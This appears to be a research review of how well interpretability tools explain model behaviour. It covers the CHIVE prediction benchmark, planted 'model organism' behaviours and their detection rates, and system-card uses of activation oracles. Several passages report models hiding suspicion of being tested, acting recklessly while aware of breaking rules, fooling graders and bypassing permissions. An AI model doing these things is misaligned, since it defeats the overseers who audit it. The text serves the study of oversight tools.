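| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools did not help Opus 4.8 on a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and the output per call for Opus on Gemma, the score with a tool stayed between 0.012 below and 0.004 above the transcript-only score, and every 95% interval for the difference included zero. They had filtered out claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they could not reproduce, but the tools also gave no benefit on the full, unfiltered set of 4,433 claims.

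The predictor did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Weighted by the number of claims of each kind, its overall accuracy works out to about 73.5% without the NLA and 71.5% with it. The NLA mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect.

In one of the harmful cases, a user asked about the goals that people set on Twitch, a streaming site. The user named no channel, but Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer. Gemma had copied "xqc" from a default value in the description of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions were about generating examples of famous streamers, so the predictor lowered its estimate that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. In another case, Gemma recommended a model that cannot generate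 text as the best choice for a chatbot. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention this limitation, so the predictor correctly predicted that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not help.

The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor already had both in the transcript. It still needed the causal connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues found this connection stated explicitly in the NLA's output for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

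### Why might a tool work on planted behaviour only?

A planted behaviour often leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. For example, researchers have trained models to give clues about a secret word without revealing it. An auditor can find the word by listing the concepts active just before the model answers and picking one that appears nowhere in the conversation. This strategy fails on randomNum because the parameter names that cause the mistake are in the prompt, along with many other things that could have caused it.

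Karvonen and colleagues think this difference explains why the tools helped in auditing games but not in their own test. This is plausible, but the two tasks also differ. An auditor in a game has to discover the behaviour, while CHIVE's predictor is told the behaviour and has to judge whether an edit would change it. The tools might do equally badly at CHIVE's task with planted behaviours, and running CHIVE on such behaviours would help separate the two explanations. The benefit in auditing games was also sometimes limited, since activation-based tools helped in AuditBench only with models trained in certain ways.

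Results from narrow tests of self-explanation have also failed to carry over. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved a score by 35 points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. They also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour about as well as the other predicted its own. Li and colleagues had used the same two models in narrower tasks and found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves.

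### What CHIVE can and cannot check

CHIVE's score is self-referential, but it avoids one kind of circularity. The label comes from new answers to an edited prompt, which neither the predictor nor the tools had access to. A mistaken explanation by Opus 4.6 therefore cannot make a wrong prediction count as right, whereas a mistaken Neuronpedia description could in Li and colleagues' test. Karvonen and colleagues also restrict the tools to reading activations. A tool that could change the prompt or the activations could run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. The transcript-only condition shows how well a predictor does without tools, which is the kind of comparison Chen recommends.

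Claude models still choose the test's behaviours and experiments, and decide whether each answer shows the behaviour. The results therefore apply to behaviours that a language model finds surprising and can explain with a clean edit.

A correct prediction also supports only a claim about inputs, such as that the names "max" and "min" cause Gemma's mistake. It does not show which attention heads process those names or how. The two procedures for XOR give the same output for every input, so no test of this kind could distinguish them. The rule against changing activations also excludes activation patching, which most circuit discovery depends on. CHIVE therefore provides no error rate for faithfulness scores.

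The negative result would be more informative with a positive control, a read-only tool known to contain the missing information. Karvonen and colleagues concede that some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The models they trained to predict their own behaviour give a little evidence that better prediction is possible. On the unfiltered claims, Qwen3-8B scored 0.015 higher than Opus 4.8 given the transcript, and a much larger Qwen model scored 0.033 higher. These gains are small, so it is unclear how much a good tool could have added.

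### The case for testing on a proxy

Anyone who can run Gemma can test what happens when the parameters have different names, without using an interpretability tool. People need such tools for questions they cannot settle by experiment, such as whether a model suspected a test but did not mention it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this problem is largely unavoidable, because researchers need to know the right answer to score a tool, and they do not need the tool if they can find that answer another way.

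They conclude that researchers should build a proxy, a test with known answers whose questions have the same form as the questions that matter. In both the test and the real cases, someone observes an unusual behaviour and wants to know why it happened. Better performance on the proxy would be some reason to trust a tool where nobody can check its answers, while failure on simple, checkable behaviours suggests it may also fail on harder ones.

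The argument depends on how much the two kinds of question have in common. In a post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues mention several differences. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly inside the model, which would make them easier for the tools to detect. Investigators also tend to follow up surprising tool outputs, which may contain more information than the average output in CHIVE.

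Another difference is how much the transcript reveals. In CHIVE it gives a strong predictor most of what it needs, but a suspicion that the model never mentions may leave no trace in the text. A tool could therefore be redundant in CHIVE and still be valuable for detecting such suspicions. However, this reply works better for claims about what a model represents than for claims about why it acted. The tools rarely stated causes even when the causes were simple, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to do so more often when the causes are complicated.

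### Does it matter how someone planted the behaviour?

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a "model organism". In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that how often a tool found planted behaviours varied greatly with how they had been planted. If the rates had been equal, we would have some reason to expect the same success on natural behaviours.

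The researchers used two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three harmless behaviours: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of military matters. They planted each behaviour using seven training methods. Some methods used example conversations, some used documents describing the behaviour, and some used DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Six of the methods added the behaviour after the model's ordinary training. The seventh, "integrated" DPO, mixed the relevant examples into an ordinary stage of training, where they made up less than 2.5% of the data.

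A behaviour that appears more often is easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all versions of a behaviour appeared at similar rates. The Italian-food versions of OLMo, for example, showed the behaviour on 9% to 15% of relevant prompts. They trained another 96 models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" that has the behaviour. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the behaviour.

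| How the model acquired the behaviour | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation, teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation, teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation, teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

These differences affect how much reassurance a failed search gives. Suppose a tool never reports a behaviour that is absent. If it finds 41.1% of hidden behaviours, finding nothing multiplies the odds that one is present by 0.59. If it finds only 5.6%, the multiplier is 0.94, so the failed search gives almost no reassurance. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know which of these rates is closer to the tool's actual rate on that model.

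Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, so the variation is not just noise between runs. But the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model, so researchers cannot simply correct for the method. Mixing in unrelated training data, which should make a behaviour harder to find, did so in only two of eight comparisons using the activation oracle. It made the behaviour easier to find in two others and had little effect in four.

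Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled behaviours are harder to find because the student learns from its teacher's ordinary writing instead of from unnatural training examples. That would make distillation a more realistic test, but a low detection rate alone does not show that it is realistic, because nobody knows how easy natural behaviours are to find. The study covers only very small models, and versions that show a behaviour equally often may still differ in other ways. *Your model organisms might be fried* raises the concern that planting a behaviour may damage a model in unrelated ways and make it less like the systems people want to audit.

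Most of these tests also compared the altered model with the original one, and the tools did worse without this comparison. Many frontier models have no equivalent version known to lack the behaviour in question.

### Where developers rely on these tools

AI companies already use interpretability to answer questions that have no known answers to check against. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes interpretability analyses indicating that the model is aware of breaking rules during some reckless actions. It also reports that the model often suspects it is being tested or graded, and does not always mention this in its written reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs. Activation oracles and sparse autoencoders are among the kinds of tool that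 gave no benefit in CHIVE.

Anthropic uses such assessments to inform its judgements about risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and argues that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of its alignment assessment. It lists as a limitation that models may be more aware of being evaluated than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to that report when it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Interpretability is only part of the evidence, so the rating could be right even if the interpretability tools are unreliable.

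Some of the cards include checks made by intervening on the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of being evaluated. Some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, while most other results hardly changed. This is better evidence than reading the activations, because it links the representation to behaviour. But Anthropic acknowledges that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the intervention may have weakened a safeguard instead of showing how the model behaves when it isn't being tested. Such experiments also need a comparison with random directions of the same size, as Reblitz-Richardson's work on refusal shows.

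Other checks are less independent. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words. It warned that the tool's descriptions may include invented details, but treated a concept as well supported if the tool mentioned it consistently at several positions in the text. Consistency rules out some random errors, but a tool with a systematic bias could make the same mistake at every position. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar objection to the evaluators used for that model, which come largely from the same model family and may agree because they share assumptions.

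The most relevant missing check is a comparison with someone who only reads the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, write that most case studies in system cards do not include one. Without it, readers can't tell how much the tool added to what the transcript already showed. They also point out that many statements about a model's beliefs imply a causal claim. If a tool indicates that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that belief. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive evidence until someone tests them by intervention.

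Karvonen and colleagues tried a comparison of this kind on four published cases in which an NLA had apparently revealed why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case and both models. Someone who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, and a list of guesses does not show which one is right. The result still suggests that investigators could have thought of these explanations without the NLA and needed it mainly to choose between explanations. The tools failed to help with that choice in CHIVE.
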